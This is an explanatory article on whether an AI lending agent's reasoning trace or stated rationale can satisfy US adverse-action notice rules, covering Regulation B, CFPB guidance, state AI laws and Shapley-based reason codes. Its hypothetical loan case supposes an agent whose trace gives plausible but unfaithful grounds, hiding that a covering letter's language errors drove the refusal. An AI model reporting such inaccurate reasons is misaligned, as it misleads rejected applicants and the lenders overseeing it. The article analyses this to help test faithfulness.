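# Can an AI agent's reasoning trace satisfy a legal duty to give reasons for an adverse decision?

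## What is a duty to give reasons, and what is an agent's reasoning trace?

A duty to give reasons is a legal rule that requires a firm or public body to tell a person why it made an adverse decision, meaning one that refuses, ends or worsens something the person asked for or had. Examples include declining a loan, cancelling an insurance policy and refusing to pay a claim. Lenders and insurers have had such duties for decades, but an AI agent may now make or draft the decision. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, calling software tools and reading documents before it acts or makes a recommendation. As it works, it writes text that reads much like an explanation, which developers call the reasoning trace or chain of thought. A firm that has the trace on file may wonder whether it can send it, or a tidied version of it, to the person it turned down.

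In a hypothetical case, an applicant asks a lender for an unsecured loan of $12,000. Debt payments take 41% of her income, and she has been in her current job for seven months. Her credit file shows five recent inquiries (records of other lenders looking at the file), and her covering letter contains language errors. An agent refuses the application. Its trace lists two grounds, her level of debt and her short time in the job. It does not list the inquiries or the letter as grounds.

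### What the reasons are for

The US Congress wrote a duty to give reasons into credit law in 1976. The Senate report on the bill, quoted in *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (Federal Reserve, Consumer Compliance Outlook), argued that lenders will refrain from discriminating only if they know they must explain their decisions. It added that rejected applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". Its examples of useful reasons include a recent change of employment and overextended finances, which are close to the two grounds in the loan agent's trace.

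Reasons also help applicants find errors. One of the five inquiries may belong to a stranger with a similar name, but the applicant is unlikely to check unless the lender tells her that inquiries counted. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) likewise point out that an applicant has no reason to check a misreported factor if the lender leaves it out of the adverse action notice, the statement that a US lender must send after an adverse decision.

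A person who knows the reasons for a decision can also build a better argument against them, and both sides can judge in advance whether an appeal has any chance, according to *The Case Against Explainability* (2023). The same paper describes how decision-makers work more slowly and carefully when they expect to have to justify the result. This effect depends on someone feeling pressure to justify the decision. When an agent decides, at most the people who set it up and check its work feel that pressure, and a lender whose software produces explanations automatically may not feel much of it.

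Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that an explanation should help an applicant understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and tell her what she could change to get a different result next time. A change that would turn a refusal into an approval is called recourse.

Explanations take time and effort, and people do not ask for one for every decision. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) found that people tend to demand reasons when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, when knowing about an error would be useful, and when there is reason to suspect one. In an ordinary US lawsuit, the complaining party must first show grounds for that suspicion. A rejected borrower does not have to, because the lender owes her reasons even if nobody alleges a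 mistake. The stated reasons are important because they may be all she ever sees of the decision.

### From the application to the refusal

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, computing each one from all the text before it. In the loan case, the lender's software gives the model its instructions, the lending policy and the application. The model writes some reasoning and then requests a tool, say a credit-report lookup. The lender's software runs the lookup and adds the result to the text. The model reasons about the result, perhaps requests a calculation of the debt ratio, and continues until it writes a decision, which the lender's system either carries out or passes to an employee. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation for its Claude models, treats the whole sequence as a single turn and requires the customer's software to send the earlier reasoning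 back with each tool result so that the model can continue from it. OpenAI says the reasoning behind a response can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

The trace is therefore part of the process that leads to the decision, and later tokens depend on it as well as on everything else in the input. Once the agent has opened the covering letter, the letter stays in the input, and the computation behind each new token can use it even if the trace never mentions it. Experiments are needed to show how often models use information that they leave out of their traces.

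A refusal of this kind leaves behind several texts, and people often speak of "the agent's reasoning" without saying which one they mean.

| Text | What it would hold in the loan case | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | All the reasoning between application and refusal, including false starts | The model that decides |
| Trace summary | A few lines that condense the raw trace | The model's provider |
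| Log of tool calls and documents | The credit-report lookup, the opening of the covering letter, the calculation that gave 41% | The lender's own software |
| Stated rationale | A sentence or two that blames debt and time in the job | The model that decides, with or after the decision |

The log is the simplest of these and in one respect the most dependable. It can show that the agent opened the covering letter, but not how much weight the letter carried. However, if the log is complete and shows that a document never reached the agent, the contents of that document cannot have influenced the decision. The model writes the stated rationale for a reader, often after the refusal has been written, and nothing ensures that it matches the trace that came before.

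Anthropic's newer models can also write progress updates, which are short notes between tool calls on what the model has just found and what it will do next. The model writes these notes for the person watching the agent, not as reasoning. But when a customer switches summaries on, the updates arrive in the same format as the summarized reasoning. The customer cannot tell them apart, so a lender that stores everything under the label "reasoning" will store progress updates under that label too.

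### What the providers hand over

A lender that rents its model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google will not normally see the raw trace. OpenAI does not expose the reasoning tokens of its hosted models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers can request a summary, but some may first have to verify their organisation. Anthropic states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Claude Fable 5.2 and most of Anthropic's other recent models return an empty field by default, and customers can opt in to a summary written by a different model.

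Google similarly returns only the final output unless the customer turns summaries on, according to its *Gemini thinking* page, whose list of models includes Gemini 4 Argon. Even then, a summary may be missing if the model reasoned very little. According to an earlier version of the page, customers pay for the full thoughts although Google outputs only the summary. Google Cloud's *Thinking*, which is written for business customers, says that Agent Studio, the company's web console, shows the "full thinking process", but then describes the display as a summarized thought process. The second description fits better with the rest of Google's documentation.

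All three companies return, or can return, the reasoning in encrypted form, so that the customer's software can pass it back and the model can continue from where it stopped. The lender can store the encrypted reasoning but cannot read it or show an applicant what it says. The lender also cannot rely on telling the model to write its inner reasoning into the answer, because Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse such a request. That warning presumably doesn't cover a request for the grounds of a decision, but such a request produces a stated rationale rather than the reasoning itself.

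There are exceptions. AWS's *Extended thinking* told customers of Amazon's cloud service to contact their account team if they wanted the full output from the older Claude 4 models. A firm can also choose a model that its developer has published for anyone to run, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. A user in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, noted that gpt-oss gives full access to its reasoning text. A lender that runs such a model on its own machines can keep the full trace.

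For everyone else, "the agent's reasoning" means a condensed version of a document that the lender has not read. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, which is probably good enough for a programmer who is debugging but less reassuring for a lender that must give reasons. Suppose the raw trace in the loan case was several pages long and contained a single remark that the letter was poorly written. A summarizer could reasonably omit the remark as a detail, but it might be the most important line in the document to a lawyer with a discrimination claim.

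### Faithful and plausible explanations

Even a complete trace may give grounds other than the ones that produced the refusal. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it identifies the factors that actually produced the decision, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that the research literature often confused the two and that this was dangerous.

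The loan refusal could have happened in two ways. In the first, the debt and the seven months in the job tipped the decision, and the agent would have refused however well the applicant wrote. In the second, the language errors tipped it, and the agent would have approved the loan if the letter had been cleaner. The trace could be word for word the same in both cases, and equally plausible, since high debt and a new job would worry a lender. But it would be faithful only in the first. In the second, it would fail the purposes of the duty: the applicant could pay down her debt and be refused again, she wouldn't know to contest the role her letter played, and a factor that may stand in for national origin would stay hidden.

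A trace can also be faithful without seeming plausible. If an agent refused a loan because of the grammar of the letter, a trace that gave this reason would be faithful, but most readers would find it a bizarre ground for refusal.

Even an experienced loan officer therefore cannot establish faithfulness by reading a trace carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg caution researchers that human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect how the model reached it. They wrote that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it. They also warned against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since any explanation short enough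 to read loses some information. The loan trace might be right about the debt, be wrong about the job and omit the inquiries, which had a small effect on the decision.

Human explanations are an imperfect standard of comparison. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite psychological research in which people gave notoriously inaccurate accounts of why they had made their decisions, and they recommend holding AI systems, for now, to a standard of explanation similar to the one for humans. A loan officer who sincerely cites the debt ratio may also have been put off by the letter. But a lender can rerun an agent's decision with one fact changed, which no one can do with a loan officer.

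In the counterfactual test, the lender corrects the language errors in the applicant's letter, leaves everything else unchanged, and has the agent decide afresh. If the refusal becomes an approval, the errors made a difference, whatever the trace contains. Wachter and colleagues use the same idea to explain decisions, with the example of an applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. The test requires neither a trace nor access to the model's internals, so a lender can apply it to a model whose provider discloses nothing.

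One rerun is not enough, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. This randomness is usually reduced by lowering a setting called temperature, but Anthropic's current models reject requests to change it. The lender has to run both versions of the application repeatedly and compare refusal rates. If *r*(*x*) is the share of runs in which the agent refuses application *x*, and *x′* is the same application with one fact changed, the effect of that fact is *r*(*x*) − *r*(*x′*). If the agent refused the original in 95 runs out of 100 and the version with the corrected letter in 40, the letter would account for a difference of 55 percentage points, and a trace that left it out would not be faithful. If the second figure were 94, the letter would have mattered little or not at all in this case.

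The test can miss reasons when either of two adverse factors is enough to trigger a penalty, a case Shanklin and colleagues describe. Suppose the agent refuses anyone with debt payments above 40% of income and anyone with less than a year in the job, and an applicant meets both conditions. Changing either fact alone leaves the refusal in place, so testing one fact at a time would identify neither as a reason, although both are. A tester can change the two together, but must first suspect that they are connected. More generally, nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore rely on substitute measures, whose results can vary between tasks and models.

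How much of this matters legally depends on which law applies. US credit law requires the lender to give the specific principal reasons for a denial. Under European data protection law, the first question is how the decision was made. According to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025), Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation covers a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, so it matters whether an employee took a real part in the refusal. For certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides for an explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken", as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) quotes it. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act covers some refusals of insurance cover as well as of credit,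 according to Consumer Compliance Outlook, whereas the refusal of an insurance claim depends on the terms of the policy and on insurance law.

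## What must a US lender tell a rejected applicant?

Two federal statutes govern what the lender must tell the applicant in the loan case. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles her to the reasons for the refusal, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to know that a credit report played a part in it. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains along with an official commentary, sets out the details of the duty to give reasons. The lender has this duty even when software makes the decision.

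### Who gets a notice, when and in what form

The Act binds anyone who regularly extends, renews or arranges credit. The U.S. Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2021) defines adverse action to include denying or revoking credit, worsening the terms of an existing arrangement, and refusing to lend roughly the amount or on roughly the terms the applicant requested. The definition excludes refusing more credit to a borrower who is behind on the same arrangement.

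The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the lender to give its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. An application is complete once the lender has all the information it normally considers. In the loan case, that is probably when the credit-report lookup returns. If the agent offers $5,000 instead of $12,000, that is a counteroffer. If the applicant does not accept it, the lender must send her a notice of adverse action within 90 days. The lender may also send that notice with the counteroffer.

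The notice must be in writing and must state the lender's decision, the lender's name and address, the federal ban on credit discrimination and the name of the agency that oversees the lender. It must also either give the reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them within 60 days, in which case the lender must reply within 30 days of her request. A lender that waits for a request may therefore be explaining a decision that is almost three months old. If it kept no record of its reasons and asks the model for them at that point, the model will write a new rationale.

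The rules are lighter for some lenders and applicants. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give all required notices and reasons orally. A business with revenues above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing.

A lender whose agent chats with customers could overlook two points in the commentary. If someone asks whether she would qualify for a mortgage, and the lender evaluates her information and tells her it would turn her down because of a past bankruptcy, the lender has denied an application and owes her a notice. An agent could easily give such an answer without anyone at the lender knowing. If an application has gaps but contains enough information for a decision, the lender cannot give "incomplete application" as its reason for refusing.

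### Specific, principal and accurate reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires only "specific reasons". Under Regulation B, these must indicate the principal reasons for the action, and it is not enough for a lender to cite its internal standards or policies or to say that the applicant's score was too low. By the same logic, "our AI system declined your application" would not be enough.

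The requirement most relevant to reasoning traces is in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, which requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender therefore cannot cite a factor it never considered, even if that factor could have justified the refusal.

The commentary does not require a specific number of reasons, though it states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. In the loan case, a notice that listed "debt payments in relation to income" and "length of employment" could be complete.

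A reasoning trace is an odd fit for the duty to give reasons. Most of a trace is argument about how the facts of the application bear on the decision, and US credit law lets the lender leave that argument out. The lender must supply a short, accurate list of factors, so a bare list of the right factors is better than a well-written trace that names the wrong ones.

Under the commentary, a lender that uses a credit scoring system may cite only factors the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must disclose such a factor even if the applicant would not see how it relates to her creditworthiness; the commentary's example is the age of her car. If the lender uses a judgmental system, in which a person assesses the application, the reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed. Lawyers can argue about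 which description fits an AI agent. The answer may matter less than it seems to whether a lender can omit a principal reason, because the regulation requires principal reasons for every adverse action, however the lender reached it.

Many lenders would use an agent alongside an older scoring model, and the commentary has rules for such combinations. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but the lender refuses her after a later assessment, the reasons must come from the later assessment. The lender cannot substitute reasons from the scorecard, even if the agent's reasons are hard to identify. If her score is neither high enough for approval nor low enough for rejection, and the lender refuses her after the later assessment, the reasons must come from both stages. If the lender automatically refuses applicants because of a single factor, such as a bankruptcy, it must disclose that specific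 factor.

### The separate list for credit scores

The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when a firm bases an adverse decision wholly or partly on a consumer report, meaning a file from a credit bureau or similar agency. It covers employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders. In its notice, the firm must tell the applicant which agency supplied the report, that she can get a free copy, and that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it.

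A lender that used a credit score must disclose the score and the "key factors" that lowered it, in order of their effect. The list normally has at most four factors, but the number of recent inquiries can be added as a fifth. The key factors explain the score, not the lender's decision, and the commentary to Regulation B states that disclosing them does not satisfy the duty to give the principal reasons for the decision. Mentioning that a credit report was used is not enough either. If the lender refused because the report showed unpaid debts, it must give those debts as a reason.

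The two lists can differ in the loan case. Suppose the agent relied on a score that came with the credit report, and the five inquiries had lowered it. The inquiries would then appear among the key factors even if they were not a principal reason for the refusal, and the applicant could discover that one of them belonged to a stranger. But an agent can also read the entries in a credit file directly, without using a score. The applicant would then learn which agency supplied the report and could order a copy, but she would receive no list of score factors to suggest what to look for.

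A rejected applicant's rights also depend on how the lender obtained its information about her. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives rental history as an example. A lender that collects documents through an agent therefore needs to know the source of each one. The log of tool calls could show this, whereas a reasoning trace might mention the rent payments without showing who supplied the record.

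### The CFPB's guidance on complex models

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) concludes that lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons even when their models are too complicated for the lenders to explain. Under the circular, a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so means it cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and its failure to understand its own methods is no defence.

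The circular's first endnote, the part most relevant to language models, covers methods that explain a model's decision after the fact. The Bureau pointed out that these explanations only approximate the model, that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, and that this may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. A rationale that an agent writes after refusing an applicant is one of these explanations. A reasoning trace comes before the decision and helps to produce it, so a lender could argue that the endnote does not apply. But a trace can also misrepresent how the model reached its decision, so it needs validating for the same reason.

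In September 2023, the Bureau released another circular, this one on the sample forms in Regulation B, which contain a checklist of common reasons for refusal (Federal Register, 2024). The Bureau wrote that a lender cannot tick the closest item if it is not the factor the lender actually used. The lender must change the form or write in the real reason, even if that reason will surprise the applicant.

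The Bureau's examples set a fairly high standard of detail. If a lender's algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender believes her profession affects her future income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit line because of where he shops, "purchasing history" would probably also be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or goods. For the second example, the Bureau cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had reduced credit lines over purchases at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

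A language model asked to word a refusal politely can introduce this kind of vagueness by turning "the letter contains many language errors" into "concerns about the overall quality of the application". The softer phrase would obscure the reason by the standard of the 2023 circular.

### Why the duty survived the withdrawal

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. It explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, that it had less need for guidance because it was cutting back its enforcement, and that it did not believe anyone's reliance on the documents justified keeping them. The Bureau added that the withdrawal was not necessarily final, and that in the meantime it would not prioritize action against firms that departed from the guidance.

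None of these reasons concerns the content of the two circulars. The Bureau claimed that many of its past documents had gone beyond the statutes, but its examples were about other subjects, including fees for account information. The circulars had never been binding. Each described itself as a general statement of policy that imposed no legal requirements on outside parties.

The Act, Regulation B and the official commentary stayed in force after the withdrawal, as the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) stressed. The group noted that the commentary had gone through public notice and comment, which makes it much harder to remove than a circular. It also expects courts to keep using the circulars' reasoning where they find it persuasive. The NCLC supports lawyers who represent consumers, so it has an interest in that outcome, but its point about the commentary does not depend on that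 interest.

Much of what the circulars required was quoted from the regulation and the commentary, including the rules on accuracy, principal reasons and ticking the closest box, and lenders are still bound by those rules. The endnote on validating explanations and the examples about professions and shopping were the Bureau's own additions, and they have lost official backing. A lender might now argue that "purchasing history" is specific enough, but it would have a much harder time arguing that an inaccurate reason is acceptable.

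### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

The CFPB amended Regulation B on 22 April 2026. Its summary in *12 CFR Part 1002* lists three changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. The most important change removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The others narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

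The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued over the rule in May. They argue that the Act permits claims based on discriminatory effects, so the Bureau had no power to exclude them. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and the last brief is due on 12 January 2027. The suit does not challenge the duty to give reasons.

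The rule may nevertheless make an honest notice less useful to rejected applicants, although they would still have the right to know the reason. Suppose the lender in the loan case discloses that errors in the covering letter led to the refusal. Under the old regulation, the applicant could have argued that judging people by their written English disproportionately harms those born abroad. Under the new one, a claim of discrimination under the Act needs evidence that the lender meant to treat her differently because of her national origin.

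A separate rule of 1 May 2026 removed the reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report to the Bureau about small-business loans. A rejected business can still obtain the reasons, but their absence from the data makes it harder to spot a lender whose stated reasons look implausible across thousands of cases.

### Who can act on an inaccurate notice

With the CFPB doing less, enforcement depends more on bank regulators, the Federal Trade Commission, the states and applicants themselves. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. The Attorney General alleged that Earnest had failed to test its automated underwriting for discriminatory effects and had sent rejected applicants notices with inaccurate reasons. The settlement covered all the allegations, so it doesn't show how much an inaccurate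 notice alone would cost a lender. No court ruled on the allegations, and the case concerned a scoring model and fixed rules rather than an AI agent. But it shows that a state will treat inaccurate reasons as a violation in their own right, even two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars.

An applicant can also sue under the Act for actual damages, plus punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case. In a class action, punitive damages are capped at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. Applicants generally have five years to sue, and those who win also recover costs and reasonable lawyers' fees. Actual damages may be hard to prove when the complaint is about the stated reasons, since the applicant must show how the wrong reasons harmed her. For example, she might have spent months paying down debt that had not caused the rejection.

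Courts have long objected to vague reasons. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a federal appeals court ruled against a car-finance company that had told a rejected buyer only that his credit references were insufficient, even though the company had taken that phrase from the official sample form.

The Act protects a lender that follows an official rule or interpretation in good faith, even if the Bureau later withdraws that rule or interpretation. This protection would not obviously help a lender that trusted a faulty trace, because the official interpretation requires accurate reasons. Regulation B separately excuses inadvertent errors, meaning mechanical, electronic or clerical mistakes that happen despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent them. Whether an unfaithful trace counts as such an error is an open question. A lender that copied traces into notices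 without checking them would struggle to show that it had reasonable procedures.

### What Colorado and California add

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act overrides state laws on credit discrimination only where they conflict with it. The Bureau may not find a conflict if the state law gives applicants greater protection. States have also begun to regulate automated decisions more generally.

Colorado's AI law, amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI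 Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The law could therefore also cover an agent that decides whether a struggling borrower may pay late.

A duty to disclose data differs from a duty to give reasons. In the loan case, Regulation B requires the lender to state the few factors that mattered most, while the Colorado law, as Crosman describes it, would require the lender to disclose everything the agent used. That would presumably include the five inquiries and the covering letter, although the trace lists neither as a ground. The applicant would at least learn that the agent had the letter. The log of tool calls and documents is the best source for such a disclosure.

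California's privacy regulator has issued rules on automated decision-making technology that businesses must follow from January 2027. When a business makes a significant decision about someone, such as whether to lend to them, that person can ask for information about the technology's logic and how the business used its output. This comes closer than federal credit law to requiring an account of how and why the decision was made, so a lender may be more tempted to answer with a reasoning trace. But the rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and the state's privacy act exempts personal information that falls under the federal financial privacy law. That law covers much of what a lender learns from a loan application.

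### Which sentences of the trace could go into the notice

Suppose the raw trace in the loan case contains the five sentences below, and the agent presents only the two about debt and employment as grounds for the refusal.

| Sentence in the trace | Could the lender use it as a reason under Regulation B? |
|---|---|
| "Debt payments take 41% of income." | Yes, if debt was a principal reason |
| "She has been in her job for seven months." | Yes, if time in the job was a principal reason |
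| "The application falls outside our lending policy." | No, because it only points to an internal policy |
| "There are five recent inquiries." | Only if the inquiries were a principal reason; otherwise they belong, at most, among the key factors behind a credit score |
| "The covering letter is poorly written." | Only if the letter was a principal reason, in which case the lender must disclose it |

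Even if the lender sent the applicant the whole trace, it would still have to pick out the principal reasons, because the notice must indicate them. Several pages of reasoning with false starts would leave her to guess which they were.

If debt and time in the job actually caused the refusal, the lender could copy the first two sentences almost word for word, or just name the factors. If either alone was enough for a refusal, the lender should list both, since she would need to fix both to get the loan.

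If the language errors made the difference, a notice with the same two sentences would be inaccurate. The agent may well have considered her debt, but the notice would omit the principal reason. The lender would have to name the errors in the letter, though naming them would not make the refusal lawful if they had served as a proxy for her national origin. Since the trace could read the same either way, the lender would need to run a counterfactual test on the letter before choosing which sentences to use.

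## How do lenders draw reasons from scoring models?

Lenders have long drawn the reasons in their notices from a score. A scoring model turns the facts in an application into a number, and the lender refuses applicants who score below a cutoff. Because the model uses a fixed list of factors, the lender can calculate how much each one contributed. An agent would replace this practice, so it is the obvious standard of comparison for a reasoning trace, though it is less exact than it looks.

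### Points scorecards

The simplest scoring model is the points scorecard, which divides each factor into categories and assigns points to each category. For recent inquiries, the categories might be none, one to three, and more than three. The lender adds up the applicant's points and compares the total with the cutoff.

Lenders calculate the points from past loans. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes the usual method, which starts from the "weight of evidence" of each category. To calculate it, the lender divides the share of defaulters who fall into the category by the share of non-defaulters who do, then takes the natural logarithm. If 20% of the borrowers who defaulted had more than three recent inquiries, against 10% of those who repaid, the ratio is 2 and the weight of evidence is 0.69. The lender then fits a regression,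 which gives each factor a coefficient, and multiplies the weight of evidence by that coefficient. The coefficients allow for the other factors in the scorecard, but the weight of evidence doesn't depend on the rest of the applicant's file. An applicant who uses 85% of her available credit gets the same weight of evidence for that factor whether she has fifteen years of clean history or two years of history with recent late payments.

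To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with a benchmark and ranks the factors by how far she fell short. Each factor has a reason code, which is a standard phrase such as "too many recent credit inquiries". The notice lists the codes for the largest shortfalls. The commentary to Regulation B accepts as a benchmark either the average points for that factor among applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, or the average among all applicants. A lender may also use any method whose results are substantially similar to either.

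The two benchmarks can produce different leading reasons even on a scorecard this simple. Suppose an applicant earns 20 points for debt and 15 for inquiries. If applicants who only just passed averaged 45 for debt and 25 for inquiries, she fell short by 25 and 10, so debt is the leading reason. If all applicants averaged 50 on both factors, she fell short by 30 and 35, so inquiries are the leading reason. Either answer would be acceptable under the commentary.

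### Shapley values

Many lenders now use machine-learned models such as gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that these models outperform simpler ones, and that institutions are unwilling to give up the advantage. The models can also respond to combinations of facts. For example, high debt may count much more heavily against someone who has just started a job than against someone with a steady one. The score is then no longer a sum of points for individual factors, so the lender needs an attribution method to divide it among the model's inputs.

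The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of car-loan companies that had never validated that their way of selecting reasons produced accurate results. Some of the companies' models used more than a thousand variables. The examiners told the companies to validate their methods.

The best-known attribution methods use Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a team among its members. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, adapted them to adverse action notices at the US bank Wells Fargo. The lender first picks an approved applicant as a reference. It then changes the reference applicant's factors, one after another, into those of the refused applicant and records how many points each change costs. The cost of a change can depend on which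 factors have changed already, so the method averages over every possible order:

*φ*(*k*) = Σ [*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*k*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *φ*(*k*) is the Shapley value of factor *k*, the number of points the method attributes to it, and *n* is the number of factors. *S* is any group of the other factors, including the empty group, and *s* is the number of factors in it. The loss *v*(*S*) is the number of points lost when the factors in *S* have the refused applicant's values and all others keep the reference applicant's, and *v*(*S* ∪ {*k*}) is the loss once *k* has changed too. Σ means the sum of the results for every possible *S*. An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it, so 3! is 6, and 0! counts as 1. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in *S* change before *k*.

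Suppose the lender in the loan case had used a scoring model instead of an agent. A typical approved applicant scores 700, and the cutoff is 660.

| Factors changed to the refused applicant's values | Points lost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 30 | 670 |
| Time in job | 10 | 690 |
| Inquiries | 15 | 685 |
| Debt and time in job | 60 | 640 |
| Debt and inquiries | 45 | 655 |
| Time in job and inquiries | 25 | 675 |
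| All three | 80 | 620 |

Debt changes first in a third of the orders and lowers the score by 30 points. In a sixth of them it changes second, after time in the job, and lowers the score by 60 − 10 = 50 points. In another sixth it changes second, after inquiries, and lowers the score by 45 − 15 = 30 points. In the remaining third it changes last and lowers the score by 80 − 25 = 55 points. The weighted average is 41.7 points. The same calculation gives 21.7 for time in the job and 16.7 for inquiries. Apart from rounding, the three values add up to the 80 points the applicant lost.

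Time in the job ranks second because of how it combines with debt. Separately, the two factors lower the score by 30 and 10 points, but together they lower it by 60. The method splits the extra 20 points equally between them.

Real models also have many overlapping factors, which can make a notice repetitive. Nair and colleagues simulated a credit card applicant with several overdue accounts. Three of the four factors that contributed most to the gap were different measures of the same late payments, so a notice with four reasons could have given her the same reason three times. When Nair and colleagues treated the overlapping measures as a single factor, late payments accounted for 76% of the gap and the age of her credit history for 30%, while her balances counted slightly in her favour.

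They also recommend restricting the model itself so that a fact such as an additional overdue account can never improve a score. Otherwise, a correctly calculated reason may make no sense. In their simulation, the restriction did not reduce accuracy on new cases.

### One refusal, several lists of reasons

The Shapley ranking is one of several that the lender could defend. The lender could instead start from the typical approved applicant and change one factor at a time, or start from the refused applicant and correct one factor at a time. It could also keep the Shapley formula but use a different approved applicant as the reference. The table shows the points that each calculation attributes to the three factors.

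| Calculation | Debt | Time in job | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, typical approved applicant (700) | 41.7 | 21.7 | 16.7 |
| One change at a time from the typical approved applicant | 30 | 10 | 15 |
| One correction at a time from the refusal | 55 | 35 | 20 |
| Shapley values, approved applicant with equally high debt (670) | 0 | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| Shapley values, approved applicant with an equally new job and as many inquiries (675) | 55 | 0 | 0 |

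When the factors are measured one at a time, inquiries rank second and time in the job ranks last. A lender using this method would include inquiries in a two-reason notice, but a lender using the Shapley ranking would not. The lender could list all the factors when there are only three, but when there are hundreds, the ranking determines which few the applicant learns about.

The corrections show what she could change to get approved. Lower debt alone would raise her score from 620 to 675, enough for approval. More time in the job would raise it to 655, just short of the cutoff, and without the inquiries it would be 640.

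The model, the cutoff and the refused applicant's application are the same throughout, but the last two rows compare her with different approved applicants. Those two scored only five points apart, yet the resulting lists of reasons have nothing in common. One had debt as high as hers, so debt is not on that list, even though lowering it is the only single change that would get her the loan. The other had the same job history and inquiries as she did, so debt is the only reason listed.

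Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often the choice of comparison group changes the leading reason. They simulated credit files, trained a gradient-boosted model and examined 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed, chosen either at random or by how similarly the model's trees sorted them and the refused applicant. Switching between the two groups changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula behind the simulation changed it for only about 7%. The choice of comparison group therefore mattered far more than the model's errors, even though both groups had scored just above the pass mark, like the applicants in the commentary's first benchmark.

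In the most pronounced case, the applicant had an account at least 90 days past due and used 53% of her credit limit. When she was compared with randomly chosen people, late payments were the leading reason, because those people used just as much of their credit but had better payment records on average. When she was compared with similar people, her heavy borrowing came first, because they had all paid late too but used only 27% of their credit.

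The same work separates a factor's share of the score gap from the information it adds about default. For example, an applicant's credit card use is informative if it raises the estimated risk of default from 10%, based on the rest of the file, to 20%. But a factor can account for a large share of the gap and add little information when other facts in the file already show the same financial stress. In the simulation, the card-use group added less than half as much information, on average, as its share of the gap would suggest. Sudjianto and Burakov note that the added information is not an adverse action reason, because the notice has to explain the score.

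### Can a lender justify one list over another?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that disagreements of this kind come from more than measurement error. People who agree that an explanation must match the model still have to decide what the explanation asserts, which comparisons would test it, and how to combine the results. The researchers rewrote eight published tests of faithfulness in a common form and showed that three existing tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

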